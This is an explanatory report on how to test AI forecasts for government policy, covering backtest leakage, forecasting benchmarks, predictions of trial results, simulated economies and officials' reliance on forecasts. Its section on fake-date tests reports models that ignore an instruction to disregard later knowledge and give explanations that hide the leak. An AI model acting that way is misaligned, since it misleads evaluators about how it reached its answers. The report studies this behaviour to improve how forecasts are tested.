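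Estimating current growth can also be hard. *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world* (Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz, 2025) reports that a series of major shocks has badly disrupted traditional forecasting methods. In slides on the Bank of England's website, Nakamura writes that AI and big data can improve near-term forecasts, but treats longer-term forecasting as an open question.

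### When the model may already know the answer

Live tests are slow, so economists often use a backtest, in which a model forecasts past events. This works well for an ordinary statistical model, because they can fit it to data up to 2007 and then use it to forecast 2008. But a language model's training data already includes accounts of 2008. Leakage occurs when a test's outcomes reach the model beforehand, through its training data or a web search, so that it can score well by recalling them instead of predicting them.

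One common remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. The Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* tried OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 2, building on an earlier study that relied on this instruction. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a Bank of Russia working paper, checked whether language models follow it.

In one of Eliseev and Seleznev's tests, the model receives the US growth, inflation and interest-rate figures from November 2008 and has to forecast a year ahead. One version of the prompt gives the date as 15 November 2008 and the other as February 2030, with the same figures in both. Both versions instruct the model to use no other knowledge of anything after November 2005. If it follows that instruction, the two sets of forecasts should differ only by chance. They compared 100 answers to each version, and repeated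 this for 80 dates from 2005 to 2025 and for forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth.

All three models tested (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed on all three variables. The differences were largest around the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. When the prompt gave the year as 2008 rather than 2030, the models usually treated the figures as the start of a recession and gave lower forecasts. Kimi-K2 often mentioned the financial stress it was supposed to ignore. DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave a sensible economic argument with no reference to real events, so an evaluator who read only its explanations would probably have missed the leak.

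A second test allows the model to use information up to the forecast date and checks for a different problem. Even a model that never uses later information was trained on a lot of text about the economy of May 2021, including the recovery from the pandemic. It has no such training data for the months after its training ended, so it may do worse in real use than in the backtest. The models failed this test too, and there were again signs of models using later information. In a forecast dated August 2008, Qwen3 cited a collapse in oil prices that mostly happened later that year.

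A model can fail this test without any leakage, because it might respond to dates in odd ways. Eliseev and Seleznev tried various future dates and found some such sensitivity, but usually too little to explain the results. A model could also pass while using knowledge it shouldn't, if it does so in both versions. The models in their study came out in 2025 and answered without extended reasoning, so newer ones need their own tests. A ministry could run these quite easily, as they need only a few statistics and a changed date.

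Some researchers train models only on text from before a given year to keep later outcomes out of the training data, but these models have so far been much smaller than the leading ones. Choosing events that happened after a model's release is easier. A model that searches the web can still find the outcome, even on pages first published before the event, because many pages are updated later.

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the web with a fixed archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments. For each question from the betting site Polymarket, the researchers choose a past date and let the model read only posts and comments from before that date. They can compare the forecast with the outcome and with the market price on the chosen date. All the models they tested were older than the events, and researchers can repeat the test with newer questions as new models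 appear.

Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models on 216 questions. The biggest relative improvement was from 0.234 to 0.179; always answering 50% would score 0.25. These scores are modest for forecasts made a day before the market closed, but the models were small and not the best available. The archive helped when people had discussed the relevant facts beforehand, and made forecasts worse when they had only speculated. These results may overstate the benefit, because Ye and colleagues kept only questions for which an automated check that took account of the actual outcomes found strong evidence in the archive.

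A ministry could build a similar test from its own files by keeping a dated copy of the statistics and briefings its staff had when they made each forecast. It could then give every new model the same information and compare the model's forecasts with the staff's.

### Explosive growth and sudden turns

Most AI forecasting tests ask yes-or-no questions, which can hide large errors about extremes. Suppose a country has 1,000 measles cases a week and two models forecast the weekly number four months ahead. Both give a 95% chance that it will be above 1,000. One gives a 10% chance that it will exceed 10,000, and the other gives a 10% chance that it will exceed a million. If the outcome is 2,000, both get a Brier score of 0.0025 on the question about 1,000 cases, even though the difference between their forecasts would matter a great deal to a hospital planner.

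A better score for this purpose adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. At a threshold of 100,000 cases, for example, the second model still gives a probability of at least 10%, so it receives a penalty there and at many other thresholds where the first model's penalty is much smaller.

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) used a score of this kind to compare about 30 language models. They measured general capability with an index of results on other tests. On American measles records from 1928 to 1962, more capable models tended to make better forecasts two weeks ahead (a correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy) but worse ones 16 weeks ahead (−0.42). The same reversal appeared in a simulated strategy game, and more capable models also did worse on long-range forecasts of Covid cases, American house prices before the crash, and prices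 during hyperinflation.

To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health intervention reversed the growth. More capable models again did worse (−0.62). When growth was linear before a similar fall, they did better (+0.61). The more capable models seem to detect exponential growth more reliably and then extend it too far. When Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models, forecast Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, its response mentioned that a currency reform could stop it. Its central forecast still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high.

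Policy partly explains these errors. In the simulated epidemics, cases fell because the authorities intervened, so a forecast of continued growth might have been a good one for a country that did nothing. This can't explain the measles results, because those epidemics ended without a vaccine, but the effect of policy is another reason to ask for separate forecasts with and without an intervention.

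The pattern has limits. The models mostly saw unlabelled numbers. When Merrill and colleagues told them that the figures were Covid cases, the more capable models did better, but identifying the hyperinflation data made no difference. High upper estimates were useful in the years when measles became widespread, and a health ministry may prefer some false alarms to being unprepared. Suppliers have released stronger models since the study, which may or may not make the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute, where all three researchers work, planned to add questions about ranges of outcomes to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

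### What a good score leaves open

A good live score justifies using a system on questions like the ones in the test, which are clearly worded and resolve within months. If a ministry wants to know whether a trading partner will impose a tariff by March, a forecast from one of the best AI systems probably deserves about as much weight as one from a very good human forecaster. It would deserve less if the ministry might respond to the forecast in a way that changed the partner's decision.

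Longer forecasts are much harder to test. If a system predicts in December 2026 what inflation will be two years later, nobody can score the forecast until December 2028, and the supplier will probably have replaced the model by then. A good record at two months isn't a safe substitute, since in the measles data the models that did best at two weeks tended to do worse at 16 weeks. Backtests can cover longer periods, but with a language model, leakage is again a problem.

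It is hard to test forecasters on rare events, even with many questions. Suppose the chance of a banking crisis is 2% a year in each of 30 countries. One forecaster correctly says 2% for all of them and another says zero. There is a 55% chance that no crisis happens that year, and then the forecaster who said zero wins with a perfect Brier score. The expected difference between their scores is only 0.0004 per forecast, so the better forecaster would need around 800 independent forecasts to expect a clear lead. A finance ministry that chose its supplier by Brier score could easily pick one that never warns of a crisis.

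More questions wouldn't help test forecasts of what a policy will do, because every question about inflation, for example, resolves under the policy the central bank chose.

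## Testing AI predictions of what a policy will do

A government can try some policies on only part of the population. For example, it can offer job-search coaching to a random half of applicants, and the later difference in outcomes between the two halves is a good estimate of the coaching's effect. Researchers can also test an AI system on a computer game, which they can replay with one decision changed. Neither method is possible for a national tax system, so some researchers simulate the whole economy and must then find ways to check the simulation.

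### Predicting the results of randomised trials

Many economists register a trial before they run it, describing the treatment and what they plan to measure. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), Vivalt gave these descriptions to language models and asked how large each effect would be. For one trial, the models had to predict by how many percentage points a set of pricing schemes would change the share of a shop's visitors who bought something. The models had no web access, and Vivalt compared their answers with results that first became public after their cut-off dates.

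The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could be tested fairly on only 862 questions, from 21 papers released since May 2026. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. A standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies from person to person. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 15, an error of that size is less than one mark.

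That sounds better than it is, because most effects in these trials were small and a forecast of zero would often have been close too. Vivalt therefore compares the models with two simple rules:

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Its square root |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.15 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| Zero every time | 0.040 | 0.20 |

By the last column, which gives large misses more weight than the median does, Astra's errors are about a quarter smaller than those of a forecast that every policy has zero effect. Part of the remaining error is chance variation in the trials, which no forecaster could predict. In the papers where Vivalt could subtract that variation, Astra's error falls to 0.12, while the error of the zero forecast stays at about 0.20.

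A well-informed official would instead average the results of past trials of the same kind of programme, which is a better rule than either of these. Vivalt tried this with an older collection of development programmes, and the rule did much worse than Astra. But the effects in that collection were larger, and after she scaled them down to match, the rule's mean squared error was 0.035 against Astra's 0.021. Luck alone would produce a gap that large about 12% of the time. She didn't ask human experts to forecast the same trials, so the study can't show whether a ministry with a good economist would gain from the model. Vivalt responds that decision-makers often have no relevant trial to consult, in which case a forecast only has to be better than the guess they would otherwise have made.

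The models' stated uncertainty was informative. Each model gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, they contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. Wider ranges came with larger errors. A ministry could use the ranges to decide where to run a pilot, since it would learn much more from testing a programme with a forecast effect between −0.1 and 0.5 than one with a forecast effect between 0.05 and 0.10.

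Leakage seems an unlikely explanation for the results. Vivalt dropped every paper whose findings might have appeared early, for example in a seminar abstract or slides. The models still beat the average of the other papers after she removed up to half of the papers they had forecast best. Three papers' plans included pilot results, which gave the models some legitimate help, and those papers supplied 611 of the 862 questions. Without them, Astra's mean squared error rose only to 0.023, because each paper counts equally in that figure however many questions it supplies.

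The sample leaves out most of the 14,103 questions drawn from the registered plans of 39 papers, because the published papers had no matching results. Nobody knows how the models would have done on those questions. Forecasts also tended to be better for studies with longer descriptions, so an official who types one line about a proposed policy should probably expect an error larger than 0.053.

### From a trial to a national policy

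The studies in Vivalt's sample test interventions such as AI tutoring, rewards for using less electricity at peak times, and support for job seekers. Some measure only how information changes people's survey answers. The two studies that come closest to national policy, on school phone bans and on limits to buying sugary drinks with American food benefits, are the only two that were not randomised.

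A forecast that is right about a trial can be wrong about the same programme at full scale. Imagine a town with 1,000 job seekers and 500 vacancies. The government coaches 100 of the job seekers in a trial, and 60 of them find work. That leaves 440 jobs for the other 900, so 49% of them find work and the trial shows a gain of 11 percentage points. If the government then coaches everyone, there are still only 500 jobs, so the gain is zero. In practice firms might create some vacancies when better applicants turn up, so the true gain would lie between zero and 11 points. An AI system that predicted the trial result exactly would score very well on accuracy but would mislead an employment ministry deciding whether to coach everyone.

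Economists can measure some of this displacement by randomising whole towns instead of individuals, but this doesn't work for effects that spread across the country, such as higher taxes to pay for the coaching. A small trial may also have better staff than a national programme could hire. The ministry should therefore ask for separate forecasts for the trial and the national programme, and treat only the trial forecast as a kind that anyone has tested.

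The trials also contain few policies that backfire. Suppose nineteen of twenty programmes improve an outcome by 0.1 standard deviations and one worsens it by 0.1. A model that forecasts an improvement of 0.1 every time has a median error of zero and a mean error of 0.01, but it fails to predict the harm from the one programme that the government most needed to know about.

### Policies that do the opposite of what people expect

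In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, the independent researcher Yanjie He (2026) tested language models on such surprises. The test uses 40 published findings about real policies, 21 of which contradict what an informed layperson would expect. For example, when Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. The models got nearly all the yes-or-no questions right. The harder questions asked whether an outcome rose, fell or didn't change, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

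| Model | All cases | Harder questions on counter-intuitive findings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.6% | 43.2% |

These figures average over five ways of asking, each repeated ten times, for 8,000 answers in all. The day-care question was among the hardest, with 39% of answers correct. Asking again didn't help much, because a model that was wrong tended to be wrong in the same way each time. Taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy on the harder counter-intuitive questions only from 69% to 72%.

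The evidence that models make these errors because the findings are surprising is mixed. On the harder questions, the models averaged 69% accuracy on counter-intuitive findings and 68% on obvious ones. But reasoning step by step before answering raised their accuracy by 27 percentage points on obvious findings and by only 14 on counter-intuitive ones. Only eight of the harder questions had counter-intuitive answers, and researchers still dispute some of the findings, including the claim that letting people carry concealed handguns increases violent crime.

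He chose findings prominent enough to be in the models' training data, so the test measures whether models use what they have probably read, not how well they predict new results. This makes their errors look worse. The errors also show that a model's average accuracy can hide weakness on particular kinds of question. Claude Opus 4.6 got more than a third of the harder counter-intuitive questions wrong, but in Vivalt's study it forecast recent trials almost as accurately as GPT-6 Astra.

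In one of the five ways of asking, the prompt mentioned a made-up consensus among analysts that the policy had had no effect. Accuracy on the harder questions then fell from 72% to 34%. Officials who want an independent forecast should not mention their department's view in the prompt.

Where nobody has run a trial, researchers can estimate what would have happened without the policy and use that estimate to score forecasts. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) does this for five policy changes on the Chinese social network Weibo. It fits a statistical model to the period before each change to estimate what activity would have been without it, and counts actual activity within 20% of that estimate as "stable". Language models and twelve people familiar with the site answer the same 40 questions. An error in the estimate can cause a correct forecast to be marked wrong. Suppose the estimate is 1,000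 posts a day and the actual figure is 1,150, so the right answer is recorded as "stable". If activity would really have been 900 without the policy, the policy raised it by 28%, but a forecaster who predicted that rise would be marked wrong. Because the 40 questions cover only five events, they are also closer to five independent tests than to 40.

### Worlds that researchers can rerun

In a simulated world, researchers can run the counterfactual instead of estimating it. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight each other. After computer players have played 60 turns, the researchers save the game and write a report with tables of each civilisation's money, cities and technology. They then copy the saved game, change one thing in the copy and let the game continue. A language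 model reads the report and forecasts what will happen with and without the change, and the researchers can score both forecasts.

The tests so far cover two changes, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Each model was scored on how much closer its predictions came to the altered game when it was told about the change than when it wasn't. All nine models improved on average, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

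This standard is easy to meet. Suppose becoming a republic raises the chance of some event from 20% to 80%, and a model forecasts 20% without the change and 25% with it. Its expected Brier score in the altered game improves by 0.0575, about as much as the best result for the republic, although its forecast rose by only a twelfth of the real increase. A better test would compare the change in the forecast between the two games with the real change in probability.

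Lee and colleagues also tested whether the word "if" alone would change a forecast. With an empty condition, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score barely changed, from 0.169 to 0.165. With the change to a republic, it rose to 0.360. They conclude that the model was responding to the change, not the phrasing. That seems right, but the model also seems to have responded badly, since 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

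Luck also affects these scores. An event with a 50% chance in both games will happen in exactly one of them half the time. The researchers plan to play each version many times and score forecasts against how often the event happens. With 100 runs of each version, the measured difference in how often it happens would typically be off by about seven percentage points, and with 1,000 runs by about two.

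There is some evidence that skill in the game carries over to the real world, but only for ordinary forecasts. Models that forecast the game well tended to do well on ForecastBench's real-world data questions. The correlation was 0.63 for events 30 turns ahead, 0.17 at 150 turns and 0.43 overall. Nobody has yet shown the same for forecasts of what a change will do. Freeciv's rules are fixed and public, and its computer players follow set routines, so they don't change their expectations when they hear about a new policy. Lucas's main objection to economic models was that they ignored how people do this. I would therefore learn more from a failure in Freeciv than from a success, because a model that can't work out what 500 gold does in a game with published rules is unlikely to know what a stimulus does to an economy.

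In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs both tests. About a year earlier, they had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because the systems didn't fully understand what conditional questions meant. The experts he spoke to expect AI to improve gradually, not suddenly. They thought it was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, and wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average intelligent person. A new test is due in a few months. Several forecasting companies already offer conditional forecasts, so a government can buy them before anyone has published a good measure of their accuracy.

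The institute's experts also suggested building a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. An AI system could forecast the economy under each election result for every combination of ten other yes-or-no facts, such as whether the country is at war. There are 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human forecaster but which a computer can handle easily. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The method still fails if the list leaves out something that affects both the policy and the outcome.

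Alexander argues that even if Freeciv is easier to forecast than the world, the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts might be similar in both. That is a reasonable starting guess. Testing it would require causal questions from outside the game with known answers, which Vivalt's trials could supply. If the models that best forecast changes in Freeciv were also the best at forecasting trial results, the game would be a much more useful test.

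### A tax experiment on simulated workers

A finance ministry can't rerun its economy or randomise its income tax, but it can build artificial taxpayers. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, used them to search for a better tax schedule. The experiment works like this:

1. The researchers create 100 workers, each played by a small language model with 8 billion parameters. Every worker has a skill level drawn to match American census data and a short biography. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success.
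2. Each worker chooses how many hours to work, from 0 to 100 a week, and earns skill multiplied by hours. The government taxes this income and shares the revenue equally among all the workers.
3. A worker's wellbeing rises with after-tax income and falls with hours. It also drops by a fixed penalty if the worker, judging in character, is dissatisfied with the tax system.
4. After 128 rounds, which make up a "tax year", another language model acting as planner sees the results and adjusts the rates in the seven American federal tax brackets. It tries to maximise social welfare, which adds up everyone's wellbeing divided by their income, so that someone earning $20,000 counts five times as much as someone earning $100,000.

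The planner's final schedule produced 93% more welfare than the real American tax rates of 2024. Karten and colleagues wanted to compare it with the schedule from economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which sets tax rates according to how strongly people reduce their income when taxes rise. With seven brackets, they couldn't estimate that response as a single number, so they tried small changes to the tax rates and kept the best schedule they found. That schedule produced 114% more welfare than the American rates.

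The planner found much, though not all, of the available improvement. But the experiment shows this improvement only among these 100 workers, who judged all three schedules. It tests whether a language model can search for a good tax policy once it knows how taxpayers respond, while a ministry's main difficulty is not knowing how they will respond. The match with census data doesn't show how real taxpayers will respond, because the researchers put in the skill levels themselves.

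The satisfaction penalty may also account for much of the 93%. The researchers set its size so that a mismatch of one tax bracket would halve a worker's wellbeing. If the American rates left every worker dissatisfied and the new rates satisfied them all, welfare would double even if no one worked or earned more.

Karten and colleagues list several limits of their simulation. Workers' skills never change, workers adjust their hours within the same tax year, and all of them run on the same small model. The biographies combine age, occupation and gender without fully reflecting how these go together in real life. The workers choose only their hours, so they can't hide income or move abroad, as real high earners might. A useful next step would be to simulate an old tax reform and compare the simulated change in hours with the change economists measured at the time.

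### Checks on a simulated economy

Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, go further in checking their simulation against real data. The basic problem, they write, is that "counterfactual responses have no observed ground truth." Their simulated households are neural networks trained to imitate how American households in a government survey changed their spending and working hours between 2014 and 2018. The simulation then uses conventional economic equations to calculate output, wages and government debt from the simulated households' decisions.

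The first check compares the simulation with the survey's later years. In 2020–24, the simulated distribution of household spending overlapped with the real one by 94.9%. This is limited evidence that the simulation can predict changes in spending, because each prediction starts from what the household was already spending. If two households swapped spending levels, the real distribution would stay the same, and the simulation would still match it even if it had predicted no change for either household.

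A policy works by changing what people do, but the simulation predicted changes much less well. Its typical error was 88% of the natural variation in those changes for spending and 94% for working hours, where predicting the average change for everyone would give 100%. Among households whose income had fallen, the typical predicted cut in spending was more than twice the real one, which is a serious error for anyone using the simulation to judge a tax rise.

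The simulation can also be checked against national totals. Its one-year forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8% of actual output, consumption and productive capital. But these totals usually change by only a few per cent a year, so repeating the previous year's figures would also come fairly close. Growth rates are a harder test. When Mi and colleagues started the simulation in 2014, its errors for output growth in 2020–24 were about the same as those of a standard economic model from 1999, and neither predicted the collapse of 2020.

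They then tested the simulation on a shock whose consequences are known. To imitate the pandemic, they cut working hours in 2020 to 92% of what households had planned and let the simulation work out the rest. Consumption and output fell, and debt rose relative to output, as they did in reality. When hours recovered in 2021, output grew by 5.2% in the simulation and 6.1% in reality, but consumption grew by only 3.1% in the simulation, compared with 8.5% in reality. Consumption is a better test than output because it depends on how households respond, whereas any model in which labour produces goods will show lower output when people work less.

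For a policy with no known result, they could only compare the simulation with another model. They asked what would happen if the government borrowed heavily in the first few years and less later, and put the same question to the 1999 model, by the economist Mark Gertler. The short-run effects were:

| Effect of early borrowing on | Economic World Model | Gertler's model |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | +0.68% | +0.24% |
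| Total investment | −2.19% | −1.95% |
| Productive capital | no change | −1.48% |
| Output | +0.10% | −0.49% |

The models all predict that people would consume more and that investment would fall, but they give different answers on whether the economy would grow or shrink. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't show which answer is right. Matching predictions wouldn't have settled it either, since two models can share a mistaken assumption.

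In one experiment, researchers let a language model try out tax policies in an economic simulation before choosing one. By 2025, simulated GDP was 8.9% higher than when the model chose without trying policies first, or 10.3% higher when the simulation included a pandemic. But the researchers used the same simulation to choose the policy and to measure its success. Picking the policy with the best simulated results also tends to select the one whose benefits the simulation overestimates most. If ten policies all had no effect, and the simulation's errors had a standard deviation of 1% of GDP, the best-looking policy would appear to raise GDP by about 1.5% on average.

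### Why a lifelike simulation can be wrong about causes

In two simulated towns, every household earns £2,000 a month and spends £1,800. Households in the first town spend 90% of whatever they receive, while those in the second always spend £1,800 out of habit. As long as incomes are steady, both towns fit the same spending data perfectly, and a language model could make the households in either town talk convincingly about money. If the government then sends every household £500, spending rises by £450 per household in the first town and not at all in the second.

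Researchers who simulate societies with language models have mostly checked whether the results look real. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 such papers relied mainly on believability. It also warns that researchers tend to confuse checks on single agents with checks on the whole simulation. For example, if the equations connecting simulated taxpayers are wrong, the simulated economy can be unrealistic even when each taxpayer behaves believably.

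How well a language model simulates even a single person depends on the question. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) measures how many real people's data an ordinary statistical model would need to predict as well as a language model. In a long-running American household survey, it would need data from about 600 people to match the language model on whether someone owns a home, but only about 20 to match it on hourly wages. A simulation of wages built on such a model would therefore start from very little knowledge. Even the stronger result on home ownership does not show that the model can predict who would buy a home because of a subsidy.

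Small choices by the programmer can also affect the results. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) warns that the wording of a biography, or how much an agent remembers, can dominate the results unnoticed. Karten and colleagues measured an effect of this kind in the tax experiment, though on the planner and not the workers. When they removed the instruction to settle on the best schedule found so far, the planner's result fell from 85% of the best known welfare to 63%.

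Running a simulation with and without a policy isolates the policy's effect, but only within the simulation. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary bot that replies to the first rude message in an online discussion. In 1,000 simulated discussions, 30% end in severe harassment without the bot and 8% with it. If the bot never makes a discussion worse, it prevents 73% of the cases of severe harassment (1 − 0.08/0.30). But if the real rate without the bot were 10%, and the rate with it were still 8%, it would prevent only 20% of them. Goyal and colleagues therefore want such results labelled as true only in the simulation until researchers have compared them with the effects of real interventions.

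The most useful test of a simulation is to compare its predicted effects with those measured in trials whose results came out after the language model's cut-off date. A ministry running this test should also ask the same model to predict the effects directly, without simulating a society. If the direct answers are just as accurate, the simulation adds nothing to the forecast. *GPS-Bench* (2026), which tests predictions against lobbying records, company filings and other public evidence, found a similar result. Training a model on the records gave the best predictions of how a policy would affect each organisation, and splitting the problem among interacting agents did no better.

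*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) proposes two tests that take less work and that a simulation can clearly fail. The first rewords the agents' instructions without changing their meaning. If a tax cut raises employment under one wording and lowers it under another, the simulation can't be used to predict the tax cut's effect. The second replaces the language models with simple rules, such as "spend 90% of income", and checks whether the results become less accurate. Passing both tests wouldn't prove that a simulation is right, but they take so little work that they can be run before every use.

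### Simulations as a source of hypotheses

A simulation that fails these tests can still suggest something worth investigating. According to *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), supporters value the method because it avoids much of the cost and delay of research on people. It also lets agents interact, which can produce results that nobody programmed. In one of Karten and colleagues' runs, three workers voted each year on who should set taxes. Two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. This result might prompt officials to ask which minority a proposed reform would hurt, though it isn't evidence about real elections.

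The agents in *GPS-Bench* are similarly useful. They didn't improve the predictions, but they make one another specific offers about what each would do and in return for what, and researchers can compare the resulting coalitions with commitments in the public record. A ministry planning a housing subsidy might learn from such a simulation that landlords could respond by raising rents. It could then check whether rents rose in places that already have a subsidy, or measure them during a pilot.

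If officials check an AI's suggestion before relying on it, a wrong one wastes only the time spent checking. The danger is that somebody skips the check. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that validation separates a decision tool from a "Magic 8 Ball", the toy that answers any question at random, and points out that people may also misuse simulations deliberately. For example, a minister could run a simulation under twenty wordings and publish only the one that gives the answer they want. Officials can guard against this by recording the wording and the number of runs beforehand, much as economists record their plans when they register a trial.

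## Measuring how far officials rely on the forecast

How much good or harm a forecast does depends on how often officials spot its mistakes and how often they ignore it when it is right. An accuracy score for the AI system doesn't measure either, but a ministry can do so by testing its own staff.

### Following too often and too rarely

Overreliance means following a wrong forecast when one's own judgement or other evidence would have been better. Underreliance means rejecting a forecast that would have corrected one's own error. To measure both, a ministry can give officials briefs on questions whose answers it knows and they don't, such as the results of recent trials. Officials answer once, see the forecast and answer again. Only briefs where the first answer and the forecast disagree are useful, because an official who already agreed with the forecast hasn't followed it.

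Say there are 100 such briefs. In 20 of them the forecast is wrong and the official's first answer was right, and in the other 80 it is the other way round:

| | Forecast wrong (20 briefs) | Forecast right (80 briefs) |
|---|---|---|
| Official switches to the forecast | 12 | 64 |
| Official keeps the first answer | 8 | 16 |

Overreliance is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, and underreliance is 16 ÷ 80, or 20%. The officials switched to the forecast 80% of the time when it was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong, so they had only a modest ability to tell the difference. The overall rate at which they followed the forecast, 76 briefs out of 100, is little evidence of that ability on its own, because they could have reached it by switching at random.

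The officials finished with 72 right answers, up from 20 at the start but fewer than the 80 they would have got by always following the forecast. Underreliance caused more of the errors than overreliance did, even though its rate was only 20%, compared with 60% for overreliance. If the forecast had been wrong in half the briefs, the same two rates would have produced 60 right answers, compared with 50 for officials who always followed it or never did. A ministry therefore can't judge the rates without knowing how accurate the forecasts are.

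With only 20 wrong forecasts, the 60% has a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so a ministry with an accurate system will probably need to plant some errors. Realistic errors are best. For example, the ministry could give officials a brief that presents the raw recession figures, 36.5% with a stimulus and 15% without one, as the stimulus's effect, and see who objects.

Asking for a first answer also changes the behaviour under test. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which is mainly about whether language models trust security software too much, notes that people rely less on AI advice if they have to decide before seeing it. Officials who normally open the forecast first may look more careful in the test than they are at work. Comparing officials who see the forecast with a control group that never does avoids this problem.

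The usual measure of reliance on a probability forecast is how far people move their own estimates towards it. An official who starts at 30%, reads a forecast of 70% and settles on 40% has moved a quarter of the way. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) records revisions like this in an online game whose players act as city managers. In one part of the game, players must enter a code within a time limit to get advice from a personal AI. This separates players who read the advice and reject it from those who never look at it, a distinction a ministry would also want to make.

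### What experiments on officials have found

Researchers have run few experiments on officials, and the results don't suggest that officials blindly follow algorithms. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw an algorithm's or a human expert's prediction of a teacher's performance, which other evidence contradicted. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 members of the public, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. But in the second, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The paper calls this selective adherence.

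The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to the algorithm, and it found no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that a recent scandal had put civil servants on their guard. The Dutch authorities had wrongly accused 30,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, using an algorithm with dual nationality as one of its inputs, according to *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*. So this evidence of selective adherence comes from members of the public, and civil servants may begin to show it too as memories of the scandal fade.

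Dutch police officers were also selective when *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) tested them with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and adding an explanation did not change their trust. The paper notes that although officers like these could correct a faulty system, a fair system is unlikely to correct their biases.

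An official who accepts a forecast only when it agrees with their own judgment gains no accuracy from it. For example, suppose an official is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and a forecast is right on 80%, with unrelated errors. They agree 56% of the time, and are right in 86% of those cases. When they disagree, the forecast is right 73% of the time, but the official ignores it. The official's accuracy stays at 60% because the forecast never changes an answer. An auditor who counted how often the official's decisions matched the forecast might wrongly conclude that AI had shaped more than half of them.

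Combining officials' own judgements with the forecast by a fixed formula would give them less room to follow the forecast selectively. *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* compares public managers' assessments of 2,000 real job candidates with an AI system's, and suggests that combining them may reduce ethnic bias.

Senior people are harder to recruit for experiments. *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026) is a registered trial whose participants say they have formal leadership responsibility. They answer three cases, and those in the treatment group then see AI advice and may revise their answers. Everyone who gets advice sees the same messages, so differences in how people revise can't come from the advice itself. The trial has no published results yet.

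### A chatbot for caseworkers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test of language-model advice, using people who do similar work outside government. The participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people claim food stamps and other benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food stamp rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, to vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

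On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, unaided caseworkers were right 38% of the time. A wrong suggestion cut this to 18.5%, and a correct one raised it to 72.9%. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, by about two-thirds, because caseworkers abandoned answers they would have got right on their own.

Even so, correct suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy more than incorrect ones lowered it. If those effects stayed the same whatever the chatbot's overall accuracy, any chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would have improved caseworkers' average score on these questions. Caseworkers whose chatbot was 96–100% accurate got about 76% of all questions right, so they missed much of the available gain. On hard questions, they reached only 65% even when every suggestion was correct. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance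 plateau".

Both mistakes seem to have happened because caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, or practically zero. Caseworkers reported following about 70% of suggestions, and there was no significant difference in how often they agreed with good and bad chatbots. More experience on the job barely helped.

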